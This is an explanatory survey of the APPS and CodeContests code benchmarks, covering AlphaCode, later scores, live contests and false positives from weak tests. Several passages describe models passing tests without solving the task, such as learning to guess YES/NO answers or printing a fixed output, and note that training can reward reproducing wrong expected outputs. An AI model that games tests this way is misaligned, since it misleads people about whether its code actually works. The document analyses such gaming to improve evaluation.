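Each site rates difficulty on its own scale, so the team sorted the problems into three levels. For example, it labeled Kattis problems introductory if they were rated below 3, interview if rated from 3 to 5, and competition if rated above 5.

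| Level | Typical problem | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | count the vowels in a string | 2,639 | 1,000 |
| Interview | a question about trees or graphs | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Competition | a task from an advanced school or university contest | 361 | 1,000 |

Competition problems were scarce, so to get 1,000 of them into the test half, the team had to accept some from Kattis that had only two tests.

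### Two formats

Some problems ask for a function and others for a whole program. In the call-based format, the problem usually supplies starter code, such as the first line of a function. The grading software calls the function and checks what it returns. In the standard input format, the program must read its input as text and print the answer.

An answer in the wrong format fails even if its calculation is correct. If the task is to add two numbers, a call-based answer could be a function `add(a, b)` that returns `a + b`. A standard input answer would have to read a line such as "3 4", split it, convert the pieces to numbers and print 7.

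The prompt contains the problem, any starter code and a line naming the format. The model has to copy the starter code into its answer, which the fine-tuned models did without difficulty.

### Full solutions and partial credit

Hendrycks and colleagues used two metrics. Strict accuracy is the share of problems for which the program passes every test. The test case average gives partial credit. For each problem, it takes the share of tests passed, and then it averages these shares over all P problems:

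test case average = (1/P) × (sum over problems of tests passed / tests in the problem)

Every problem counts equally, however many tests it has. In this made-up case with two problems, the two metrics rank the systems in opposite orders:

| System | Problem 1 (4 tests) | Problem 2 (10 tests) | Test case average | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | passes 4 | passes 0 | 50% | 50% |
| B | passes 3 | passes 9 | 82.5% | 0% |

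System B may have two nearly correct programs that each overlook an unusual input. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a program like this, which had to find the integer closest to a given number, excluding those on a forbidden list. It passed 13 of 15 hidden tests but never considered 0 as an answer. Partial credit distinguishes such a program from one that fails every test.

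But a program can also earn partial credit without attempting the problem. Suppose the task is to decide whether the letters of a word can be rearranged into a palindrome, and six of the ten tests expect NO. The program `print("NO")` never reads the word, but it passes 60 per cent of the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues found that models easily learned to recognise when the answer had to be YES or NO.

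Strict accuracy mostly prevents this, but not when a problem has very few tests. If YES and NO are equally likely, the one-line program passes two tests a quarter of the time and 20 tests about once in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues checked some of their problems with two or three tests by hand and thought the effect on scores was small. Li and colleagues later estimated a false positive rate of 60 per cent for APPS.

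### The first scores

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and the openly available GPT-Neo on the training half. They didn't fine-tune GPT-3, but put two solved examples in its prompt. With one program per problem, the results were:

| Model | Parameters | Tests passed: introductory (%) | Interview (%) | Competition (%) | Problems solved: introductory (%) | Interview (%) | Competition (%) |
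|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | 5.64 | 6.93 | 4.37 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 7.40 | 9.11 | 5.05 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 14.68 | 9.85 | 6.54 | 3.90 | 0.57 | 0 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0 |

GPT-Neo passed about 15 per cent of the tests on introductory problems but fully solved only 39 of the 1,000. It solved 56 of the 5,000 test problems in all. No model solved a competition problem, even with five attempts.

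On average, both GPT-2 models passed a larger share of the test cases for interview problems than for introductory ones, even though the interview problems are harder and the models solved a smaller share of them. This may be because more interview problems had answers that were easy to guess.

GPT-3, the largest model, did worst. About 59 per cent of its programs for introductory problems contained syntax errors, compared with roughly 3 per cent of GPT-Neo's. GPT-3 solved three problems, one of them at interview level. In that problem, two players take turns subtracting from a number. The first may subtract only even numbers and the second only odd ones, and a player who can't move loses. If the number is even, the first player wins by subtracting all of it. If it is odd, the first player must leave an odd number, which the second player can subtract in full. GPT-3's program checked only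 whether the number was even. Hendrycks and colleagues couldn't tell whether this solution came from reasoning, memorization or chance.

### Codex and the time limit

Chen and colleagues tested the largest Codex model on APPS a few months later. They reported only strict accuracy, saying that Hendrycks and colleagues had used partial credit just to reduce noise while scores were so low. They added one example input and output to the prompt to show the format, rather than fine-tuning Codex on APPS.

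Codex's developers also used the examples in the problem descriptions to choose among answers. They had Codex write 1,000 programs per problem and kept those that passed three examples from the description. They then ran the full set of tests on an answer drawn from the remaining programs. Contestants similarly try their code on the examples before submitting it.

Programming competitions set time limits because a slow method can be useless for large inputs. For the problem about even substrings, GPT-2 wrote a program that checks every substring, and a string of 10,000 digits has about 50 million of them. A number is even if its last digit is, so an even digit in position 4 ends four even substrings. A faster program can therefore just add up the positions of the even digits, which for 1234 gives 2 + 4 = 6. GPT-2's slow program passed all 18 tests, so the test strings were probably short.

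Chen and colleagues stopped a program after three seconds. They separately counted programs that gave no wrong answer but ran out of time on at least one test:

| Codex procedure | Introductory: in time (%) | With slow programs (%) | Interview: in time (%) | With slow programs (%) | Competition: in time (%) | With slow programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 4.14 | 4.33 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
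| Any of 100 attempts | 20.20 | 21.57 | 2.04 | 3.99 | 1.05 | 1.73 |
| Any of 1,000 attempts | 25.02 | 27.77 | 3.70 | 7.94 | 3.23 | 5.85 |
| One program chosen from 1,000 with the examples | 22.78 | 25.10 | 2.64 | 5.78 | 3.04 | 5.25 |

On interview problems, allowing slow programs more than doubled Codex's score for 1,000 attempts. Codex often seems to have found a method that worked but was too slow. But some of the slow programs may have been wrong, because a program that runs out of time produces no answer to check.

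On introductory problems, a single program chosen using the examples did better than 100 attempts with no selection, and almost as well as 1,000. But for problems with few tests, the full set of tests may have checked little beyond the examples.

### Scores since 2022

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode on the training half of APPS. APPS lacked some of the information that their full method needed, such as difficulty ratings. They left out their own CodeContests training set, which overlaps with the APPS test problems. *CodeRL* (2022) reports scores for a 770-million-parameter model trained on the same half, with rewards for passing tests.

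Later scores come mostly from general-purpose models that make several attempts. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (Pujar, Ceka and colleagues, 2025) lists results for CodeChain, a 2023 method in which a model divides its program into functions and revises it using promising functions from earlier attempts. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the newest scores by difficulty level in *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework*. They tested GPT-4o alone and in a system of three agents. One agent plans the work and writes tests, another writes programs, and the third scores the programs and the tests.

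| System | Year of result | Procedure | Introductory (%) | Interview (%) | Competition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2021 | one program | 3.90 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Codex | 2021 | five submissions from 1,000 programs | 24.52 | 3.23 | 3.08 |
| AlphaCode, 1 billion parameters | 2022 | five submissions from 50,000 programs | 20.36 | 9.66 | 7.75 |
| CodeRL | 2022 | five submissions from 1,000 programs | 25.61 | 9.53 | 8.91 |
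| CodeChain with GPT-3.5 | 2023 | repeated revision | 54.5 | 28.1 | 12.4 |
| CodeChain with GPT-4 | 2023 | repeated revision | 71.1 | 55.0 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2026 | model alone | 63.8 | 43.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o with three agents | 2026 | repeated testing and revision | 92.1 | 77.5 | 38.0 |

The rise since 2021 is far too large to come from differences in procedure alone, but smaller gaps are hard to interpret. Pujar and colleagues copied each score from its original paper and warn that prompts and grading software varied. They list an overall score of 61.5 per cent for CodeChain with GPT-4, but its scores by level would average 51.9 per cent on the test half's mix of problems, so the figures probably come from different sets of problems. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 appear to have no published APPS scores by level.

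Published scores can differ even for a single system. *CodeRL* reports a pass@1 of 7.08 per cent for its model on introductory problems, but *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists 4.90 for the same method and model. *RLTF* (2023) reports a lower pass@1 and a higher pass@5 for CodeRL than the CodeRL paper does, and notes that others had similar trouble reproducing its results.

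Many researchers also change the problems. *Effective Large Language Model Debugging with Best-first Tree Search* (2024) uses 300 call-based problems from the training half, each with at least ten tests. In *Planning-Driven Programming* (2024), GPT-4o first rewrote the problems to include a function signature and visible tests. A score from either paper is weak evidence of performance on the official test half.

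Partial credit is still in use too. Tang and colleagues report both metrics for 300 problems that earlier researchers had sampled from the test half:

| System | Problems solved (%) | Average share of tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 19.67 | 36.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 28.70 | 47.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.67 | 43.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 35.70 | 52.80 |
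| FixAudit, based on the 7-billion model | 46.67 | 67.65 |

GPT-4o-mini solved more problems than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but passed a smaller share of the tests, as in the made-up case of systems A and B. With only 300 problems, some of this reversal could be chance. FixAudit is Tang and colleagues' own system, which uses one model trained both to repair a program and to write tests that expose its remaining mistakes. FixAudit may call the model up to 20 times per problem, so its lead over the larger models reflects extra attempts as well as better training.

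### APPS as training material

The training half of APPS is far larger than MBPP's training set, and its problems come with tests and human solutions, so researchers soon used APPS to train models as well as test them. *PyTester* (2024), which trains a model to write tests instead of programs, used APPS because no other suitable dataset was large enough.

The tests are especially useful for reinforcement learning, because software can turn their results into rewards. *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward of 1 if the program passes every test, −0.3 if it fails any, −0.6 if it crashes and −1 if it can't start because of an error in the code.

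A model that almost never solves a problem rarely receives the positive reward. Dou and colleagues therefore make the problems easier at first by showing the model most of a human solution and having it write only the end. As the model improves, they show it less of the solution, until it has to write the whole program from the description.

Training a model on test results can also reward or penalise code that never ran. In one APPS solution that Dou and colleagues examined, only 75 per cent of the code ran on a test input, because the rest handled other cases. Their method ignores the code that did not run when it updates the model.

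Training on APPS can improve results on other benchmarks. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 770-million-parameter model trained on APPS but not on MBPP. With 80 attempts per task, it solved 68.2 per cent of MBPP, compared with 61.4 per cent for a Google model with 137 billion parameters.

The TACO dataset combines APPS with CodeContests and newer competition problems, according to *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (2024). Researchers also still use APPS for testing, and *MAS-OPD* (September 2026), a paper on training groups of cooperating models, includes it among its code benchmarks.

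### Defects and a cleaned version

Hendrycks and colleagues stated that no information was missing from individual problems, but Dou and colleagues found some that lacked test inputs, expected outputs or a reference solution. They also found reference solutions that didn't run and others whose outputs differed from the expected ones. Li and colleagues found descriptions in Russian, a problem with no description and problems without examples.

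These faults matter more in training than in testing, where they lower a score by a few points. If the expected output is wrong, reinforcement learning penalizes correct programs and may reward a program that reproduces the error.

Dou and colleagues therefore made a cleaned version, APPS+. They removed problems with missing parts and standardized the format of all inputs and outputs. They then ran the tests and examined each problem by hand, discarding those whose solutions were incomplete, irrelevant or dependent on missing libraries. When outputs disagreed, they reread the description and either corrected the expected output or dropped the problem.

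APPS+ has 7,456 problems, about a quarter fewer than the original APPS. The original training half has only 5,000, so APPS+ must include problems from the test half. The original APPS is therefore not a fair test of a model trained on all of APPS+.

On the test portion of APPS+, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder improved as follows:

| Training | Introductory (%) | Interview (%) | Competition (%) |
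|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.4 | 18.7 | 3.6 |
| Fine-tuning on APPS+ solutions | 50.1 | 19.0 | 6.4 |
| Dou and colleagues' reinforcement learning | 59.7 | 23.5 | 8.6 |

Reinforcement learning helped much more than copying the human solutions, at least on introductory and interview problems. The competition scores are consistent with a set of about 140 problems, so the gain from 3.6 to 8.6 per cent would mean only seven more problems solved.

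Cleaning doesn't add tests to a problem. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) needed thoroughly tested problems for CodeJudge-Eval, a benchmark in which models judge whether a given program is correct. They kept only APPS test problems with more than 20 tests at introductory level, 80 at interview level and 40 at competition level, which left 457 of the 5,000. These thresholds are stricter than ordinary grading requires, so a problem with fewer tests can still be sound.

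## CodeContests: competition problems split by date

CodeContests is a set of 13,610 problems from programming contests. Li and colleagues at DeepMind built it to train and test AlphaCode, a system they presented in February 2022. It differs from APPS mainly in that its makers generated many extra test cases and every problem in the test set is newer than all the training data.

### How a programming contest works

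Contestants usually get 5 to 10 problems and about three hours. They send their programs to a server, which runs each program on hidden tests and reports whether it passed, though not always why it failed. Wrong submissions and lost time lower a contestant's score. Codeforces, which supplied all the validation and test problems, holds contests weekly, and tens of thousands of people take part.

Li and colleagues use a Codeforces problem called "Backspace" as their example. Somebody types a string s one character at a time, but may press the Backspace key instead of typing any of the characters. This deletes the last character still on the screen, or does nothing if the screen is empty. The program has to decide whether the result can be a second string, t. The problem statement gives four examples:

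| s | t | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `ababa` | `ba` | YES |
| `ababa` | `bb` | NO |
| `aaa` | `aaaa` | NO |
| `aababa` | `ababa` | YES |

In the first example, pressing Backspace in place of the first and fourth characters leaves `ba`.

Trying every combination of keys would take too long. A string of 100 letters has more than 10^30 combinations, and the strings in this problem can have up to 100,000 letters. The program must finish within two seconds.

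A faster method works backwards from the ends of the two strings. If the last letters match, the program crosses off both. If they differ, the typist must have pressed Backspace in place of the last letter of s, which also removes an earlier letter, so the program crosses off two letters of s. For `ababa` and `bb`, this leaves `aba` after one step and `a` after two. The last `a` doesn't match `b`, so the answer is NO. AlphaCode generated a solution that uses this method. Codeforces rates the problem 1500, a medium difficulty on a scale from 800 to 3500.

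The statement contains no hint to work backwards. A contestant has to find the method before implementing it, whereas a HumanEval docstring usually describes what to implement. The median CodeContests description has 1,628 characters and the median solution 606, about four times the HumanEval medians of 396 and 148.5.

Part of the difficulty is working out what calculation a story requires. One problem describes a schoolgirl who repeatedly changes stretches of a number sequence and wants to make its largest value as small as possible. The answer is the bitwise AND of all the numbers, which has a 1 only in the binary places where every number has a 1. When Li and colleagues replaced the story with a one-sentence request for this calculation, the share of correct programs from a small version of AlphaCode rose from 12 to about 55 per cent. The share also rose for the other four problems they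 simplified, two of which they had written themselves.

### The data and the split by date

The training part combines pages from Codeforces with two older collections, Description2Code and CodeNet. The three parts cover different periods:

| Part | Problems | Period | Example tests per problem | Hidden tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 13,328 | up to 14 July 2021 | 2.0 | 14.8 | 79.1 |
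| Validation | 117 | 15 July to 20 September 2021 | 1.5 | 12.9 | 190.0 |
| Test | 165 | after 21 September 2021 | 1.7 | 9.4 | 192.7 |

Each problem comes with correct and incorrect human submissions in C++, Python and Java. The average training problem has 493 submissions in C++, of which 27 per cent are correct, plus 281 in Python and 148 in Java, of which nearly half are correct. Li and colleagues trained AlphaCode on both kinds, with a label in the prompt marking each program as correct or incorrect. When AlphaCode generated its own programs, they always set the label to "correct".

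The split by date is meant to put a model in the position of a human contestant, who can study old problems but has never seen the new ones. Many contestants publish their solutions after a contest, so the cut-off applies to both the contest problems and the GitHub code in AlphaCode's training data. The split ensures that a model has not seen the test problems or their solutions only if its own training data ends before those problems appeared.

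Li and colleagues checked the effect of splitting by date by running one solution from every training problem on the validation problems. With a random split, these solutions solved 4.1 per cent of the validation problems, so some problems must have been close copies of others. With the split by date, they solved none.

A model might still copy the important parts of an old solution. Li and colleagues looked for the longest passages that AlphaCode's programs shared with the training data, and found mostly routine code for reading input. Human solutions shared passages of similar length with that data.

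In *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022) compared 44 of AlphaCode's programs with 31,736 human submissions to the same 22 problems. They broke each program into runs of three consecutive symbols, then divided the number of runs found in both programs by the number found in either, so identical programs score 1. The human program closest to each AlphaCode program scored 0.56 on average in C++ and 0.50 in Python. In four cases the two programs were identical.

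This resemblance is weak evidence of copying. The problems appeared after AlphaCode's training data ended, so it could not have trained on these submissions. The four identical cases were also rated 800, the lowest on the scale, and there are few sensible ways to write a very short program.

### Making extra tests

Codeforces publishes its hidden tests after a contest but cuts off those longer than about 400 characters. This left Li and colleagues with few complete tests, most of them short. They made more by mutating the inputs they had, which meant randomly raising or lowering whole numbers, swapping or replacing characters in strings, and flipping digits in binary inputs.

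A mutated input needs a new expected output. In "Backspace", for example, changing one letter turns `ababa` into `abbba`, which changes the answer from NO to YES if t is still `bb`. The software ran 30 correct human solutions on each mutated input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output, which became the expected output.

This check also helps remove invalid inputs. The first line of a "Backspace" input gives the number of pairs of strings that follow. If a mutation raises that number from 4 to 5, there is no fifth pair to read, and the human solutions may crash or disagree. The software stopped after 200 new tests or 10 hours of processor time per problem. It produced fewer than 200 tests for 6.3 per cent of problems, mostly because their input formats were too complex.

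Changing a few characters doesn't turn a short input into a long one, so the new tests rarely expose slow programs. Lertbanjongngam and colleagues ran AlphaCode's programs on the largest inputs each problem allowed. At least eight of the 22 C++ programs and five of the 22 Python programs took more than five seconds, although all had counted as correct solutions. The most similar human-written C++ programs all finished in under 1.5 seconds.

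Li and colleagues then kept only the validation and test problems that had at least five hidden or generated tests with at least two different outputs among them, so a program that always prints NO cannot pass. The extra tests and this filter together cut the estimated false positive rate from 62 to 4 per cent. Two later versions, CodeContests+ and CodeContests-O, revise the tests again.

The grading software ignores capitalization and spacing, and accepts decimal numbers that are off by less than 0.00001. About a quarter of the validation problems have several correct outputs. In one, for example, a program must print n different sequences of properly nested brackets, and any valid choice is correct. But CodeContests accepts only the output that most human solutions print, so a correct program can fail. Li and colleagues considered accepting any output from a human solution, but this let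 through many more wrong programs.

### Ten submissions from many samples

Contestants cannot submit thousands of programs in the hope that one works, so Li and colleagues measure n@k, the percentage of problems a system solves when it writes k programs for each problem and submits at most n of them. The system may use the examples in the problem statement to choose which programs to submit, but not the hidden tests. A problem counts as solved if any submitted program passes every test.

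They mostly use 10@k. Under pass@k, the system can submit all k programs, so pass@k is the same as k@k and is an upper limit on 10@k. The gap between the two shows how many problems a system fails because it chose the wrong programs to submit.

Suppose a system writes 100,000 programs for one problem. Of these, 1,000 give the right output for the examples, and 50 of those 1,000 are fully correct. The chance of solving the problem depends on which programs the system submits:

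| Programs submitted | Chance that at least one is correct |
|---|---|
| 10 picked at random from all 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 10 picked at random from the 1,000 that pass the examples | 40% |
| all 100,000, as in pass@k | 100% |

To reduce noise, Li and colleagues usually average over many random groups of k programs drawn from a larger pool, much as the pass@k estimator does.

### How AlphaCode chooses its submissions

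AlphaCode's largest model has 41 billion parameters. Li and colleagues first trained it on 715 gigabytes of GitHub code in 12 programming languages, then fine-tuned it on CodeContests. The variety of languages helped. With 100,000 samples per problem, a smaller model trained on all 12 solved 21.5 per cent of the validation problems, compared with 15.5 per cent for one trained only on Python. The Python-only model also had to write all its answers in Python, which may explain part of the gap.

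For each new problem, AlphaCode generates up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. Codeforces labels its problems with a difficulty rating and tags such as "greedy" or "number theory", but contestants can't see these during a contest. AlphaCode's prompts therefore contain random ratings and tags instead, which lead the model to generate programs that take different approaches.

One problem gives a prime P of at least 5 and asks for two different numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide P. Since P is odd, 2 and P − 1 both leave a remainder of 1. With the tag "brute force", the model tended to write a loop that searched for an answer, and 9 of 2,048 programs were correct. With the tag "number theory", it more often printed the answer directly, and 29 were correct.

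Like Codex on APPS, AlphaCode next discards every program that fails the examples in the problem statement. This removes about 99 per cent of the programs and leaves none for roughly one problem in ten. Many other problems still have thousands of programs left, and a lot of these do the same thing in slightly different code.

To avoid wasting submissions on such duplicates, AlphaCode groups the programs by behaviour. A second model generates 50 new inputs from the problem description. AlphaCode runs the remaining programs on these inputs and clusters those that give the same outputs for all 50. The second model doesn't have to supply the correct outputs, because AlphaCode only compares the programs with one another. AlphaCode then submits one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to a total of ten.

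Starting with the largest clusters worked best, probably because correct programs behave alike while wrong ones fail in many different ways. If the 50 correct programs in the made-up case above formed one of the ten largest clusters, AlphaCode would be certain to submit one of them. Ten random picks from the 1,000 would include a correct program only 40 per cent of the time.

### AlphaCode's scores on the dataset

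The largest model solved these shares of the problems with at most ten submissions each:

| Samples per problem | Validation, without clusters (%) | Validation, with clusters (%) | Test, without clusters (%) | Test, with clusters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9 | 21.0 | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| 10,000 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 23.2 | 25.4 |
| 100,000 | 28.2 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 29.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8 | 34.2 | not reported | not reported |

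AlphaCode's best-known score is 34.2 per cent, or 40 of the 117 validation problems, with a million samples per problem. Li and colleagues also used these problems to adjust AlphaCode's settings, so its score of 29.6 per cent on the test problems is a better estimate of how it would do on new ones.

Multiplying the number of samples by ten usually added two to nine percentage points, so each further gain of similar size needs ten times as many samples as the last. Larger models gained more from extra samples than smaller ones did.

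AlphaCode solved mostly easy problems. With 100,000 samples, the results by difficulty were:

| Codeforces rating | Validation problems | Solved (%) | Test problems | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1100 | 29 | 62.4 | 37 | 69.5 |
| 1200–1500 | 18 | 17.3 | 21 | 35.4 |
| 1600–1900 | 20 | 15.9 | 25 | 20.6 |
| 2000–2300 | 19 | 19.7 | 31 | 13.8 |
| 2400–2700 | 15 | 7.8 | 26 | 7.8 |
| 2800–3100 | 8 | 14.9 | 13 | 7.5 |
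| 3200–3500 | 8 | 31.6 | 12 | 0 |

The 31.6 per cent for the hardest validation problems is probably misleading. There are only eight of them, and Li and colleagues warn that the tests often accept programs too slow for a real contest. This affects hard problems most.

### AlphaCodium

Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman (2024), in *Code Generation with AlphaCodium*, used the same validation and test sets but took general-purpose models through a fixed series of steps instead of training their own. The model first restates the problem as a list of points and explains why each example input leads to its output. It then proposes two or three methods, ranks them and writes six to eight further tests. Finally, it writes a program, then runs and repairs it until the tests pass or it reaches a limit on attempts.

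The method follows this order because writing a test is easier than solving the problem. A person can work out by hand what "Backspace" should print for two short strings without knowing a fast method. But some of the model's tests have wrong answers, and the model could break its program by changing it to pass one of them. Ridnik and colleagues therefore start with the examples from the problem statement, which are known to be right. Every test the program passes becomes an "anchor", and any later repair must still pass all the anchors.

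They report these pass@5 scores:

| Model | Validation, single prompt (%) | Validation, AlphaCodium (%) | Test, single prompt (%) | Test, AlphaCodium (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 19 | 44 | 12 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 | 25 | 8 | 17 |
| DeepSeek, 33 billion parameters | 7 | 20 | 12 | 24 |

AlphaCodium calls the model 15 to 20 times for each solution, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts rather than from its particular steps.

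AlphaCodium with GPT-4 and AlphaCode score practically the same on the test problems, although Ridnik and colleagues state that their best results beat AlphaCode's. They compare AlphaCodium's 29 per cent with the 28 per cent AlphaCode scored without clustering. With clustering, AlphaCode scored 29.6 per cent, but it had ten submissions per problem and AlphaCodium had five. The two systems differ more clearly in how often they use a model. AlphaCode generated 100,000 programs per problem, while AlphaCodium needed about 100 calls to GPT-4. A call to GPT-4 may use much more computing power than a sample from AlphaCode, so we can't work out from these counts how much computing power AlphaCodium saved.

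### Contest problems attempted afterwards

Li and colleagues also tested AlphaCode outside the dataset, on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021 that each had more than 5,000 participants. They submitted its programs after the contests had ended, so Codeforces graded them with its full tests, including the long ones missing from CodeContests. To rank AlphaCode, they estimated when it would have submitted each program if 7,500 of Google's AI chips had been running throughout the contest.

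AlphaCode finished in the top 54.3 per cent on average, slightly below the middle of the field. Its average result in individual contests ranged from the top 20.9 per cent to the top 73.9 per cent. The overall average depends on how fast AlphaCode is assumed to work, and would be 48.4 per cent with the smallest possible time penalties and 77.2 per cent with the largest. The hardest problem it solved within ten submissions had a rating of 1700.

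Li and colleagues also estimated that AlphaCode's Codeforces rating would be 1238, higher than that of 72 per cent of recently active users. Its average place in contests was just below the middle, and they suspect the two results differ because stronger programmers compete more often, which makes the field in a typical contest stronger than the whole group of users.

AlphaCode had one advantage over human contestants. For problems with several correct answers, Li and colleagues replaced the example outputs with those that most human solutions print, which nobody could have known during the contest. This affected about five of the problems AlphaCode solved.

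AlphaCode's successor, AlphaCode 2, starts from Gemini Pro, a general-purpose Google model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes fine-tuning Gemini Pro on an enlarged CodeContests with about 15,000 problems and 30 million human-written programs. AlphaCode 2 also groups its programs into clusters, but uses another fine-tuned model to pick the most promising program from each of the ten largest.

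The test consisted of 77 problems from 12 recent Codeforces contests. AlphaCode 2 solved 43 per cent of them and the original AlphaCode 25 per cent, both with up to ten submissions. Google DeepMind estimates that AlphaCode 2 would have beaten 85 per cent of the contestants on average. AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples per problem to match AlphaCode's result with a million. CodeContests supplied training data, but the 43 per cent is not a score on its test set.

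By 2026, much smaller systems could solve problems from the hardest student contests. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) presents an openly available model with 30 billion parameters that reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, and the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams.

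A Chinese technology outlet made a more informal comparison in November 2026, using a Codeforces problem that was five days old. Only the winner among 519 contestants had solved it, with ten minutes left in the two-hour contest. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra produced a program in 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in 15.5. Both programs agreed with a slow but reliable method on 10,000 small cases and with each other on six large ones. The outlet never submitted the programs to Codeforces, so one or both might have failed the site's full tests. The contestants had seven problems to solve during the contest, while the models had only this one.

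New competition problems keep appearing, but those in the CodeContests test set date from 2021. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark continually updated with new problems from Codeforces, ICPC and the IOI.

### Live contests in 2025 and 2026

Some developers have run their systems during live contests, when no solutions are available online. In 2024, a specialised OpenAI system narrowly missed a medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics. A year later, a general-purpose OpenAI model won gold, and only five of the 330 human contestants did better, according to The Decoder.

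At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems within the student teams' five-hour limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that this would have been enough for first place. Google DeepMind (2025) entered Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which reached gold-medal level but solved fewer problems.

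The Japanese site AtCoder holds annual finals in two divisions. Only the algorithm division, in which a program must calculate an exact answer efficiently, resembles CodeContests. In the heuristic division, contestants try to get the best score they can on an open-ended task, as Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* explains. An OpenAI model came second in the ten-hour heuristic final of 2025, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, according to heise's *AI loses in coding duel*. An agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI later won a regular AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people, using about $1,300 worth of computing.

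In 2026, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division, beating every human finalist in an exhibition match at an event that OpenAI sponsored. Observers considered two of the problems exceptionally difficult, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) gives more detail about the conditions behind the IOI result from the same year. It describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models that repeatedly writes, tests and improves different solutions. On the 2025 problems, attempted after the contest, this procedure raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 291 to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. A 550-billion-parameter version then ran during the 2026 contest under the same limits on time, internet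 access and submissions as the students. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. An IOI score is a total of points on a handful of problems, so it can't be converted into a percentage on CodeContests.

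## Wrong programs that pass the tests and right programs that fail

Task 11 of MBPP is to write a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. When Austin and colleagues read their best model's solutions, they found that every one deleted all occurrences instead. The solutions passed anyway, because the character never appears more than twice in MBPP's three tests. A harder test exposes the mistake:

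| String | Character | Correct result | Result of deleting all occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hello` | `l` | `heo` | `heo` |
| `abcda` | `a` | `bcd` | `bcd` |
| `PHP` | `P` | `H` | `H` |
| `hellolloll` (harder test) | `l` | `helollol` | `heoo` |

To estimate how common such false positives were, Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 of the 500 test tasks. The model had solved 33 of the 50 with the original tests, but only 29 with the harder tests added. So for about 12 per cent of the tasks originally counted as solved, no program passed the harder tests. The sample is small, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 27 per cent. A task counted as solved if any of 80 programs passed, so these figures don't show how many individual programs passed by mistake.

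### Reading accepted programs by hand

Li and colleagues checked individual programs. For each dataset, they randomly chose 50 problems that a small version of AlphaCode had apparently solved, and examined one accepted program per problem:

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Samples per problem | Wrong (%) | Wrong or too slow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60 | 70 |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30 | not applicable |
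| CodeContests, original tests only | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62 | 88 |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4 | 46 |

The last row reflects both the extra tests and the removal of problems with too few tests. Its 4 per cent is two wrong programs out of 50. The 46 per cent in the last column is those two plus 21 programs that gave correct answers but were too slow, so almost half of the accepted programs would probably have failed in a real contest.

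These rates depend on the number of samples. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but one in a thousand of its wrong programs happens to pass the tests. The chance that the problem counts as solved is 0.1 per cent with one sample, 63 per cent with 1,000 and almost 100 per cent with 10,000. Weak tests therefore inflate pass@100 more than pass@1. AlphaCode had far fewer samples per problem on APPS and HumanEval than on CodeContests, so the comparison, if anything, understates how much better the added tests are.

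### Why APPS has two very different error rates

Hendrycks and colleagues had put the false positive rate of APPS below 1 per cent, even for problems with only two or three tests. They read every program by GPT-Neo that had passed on such problems:

| Tests per problem | Problems | Accepted programs | Wrong programs among them | Share of accepted programs that were wrong | Rate in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
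| 2 | 890 | 12 | 8 | 8/12 = 67% | 8/886 = 0.9% |
| 3 | 765 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 = 17% | 1/760 = 0.1% |

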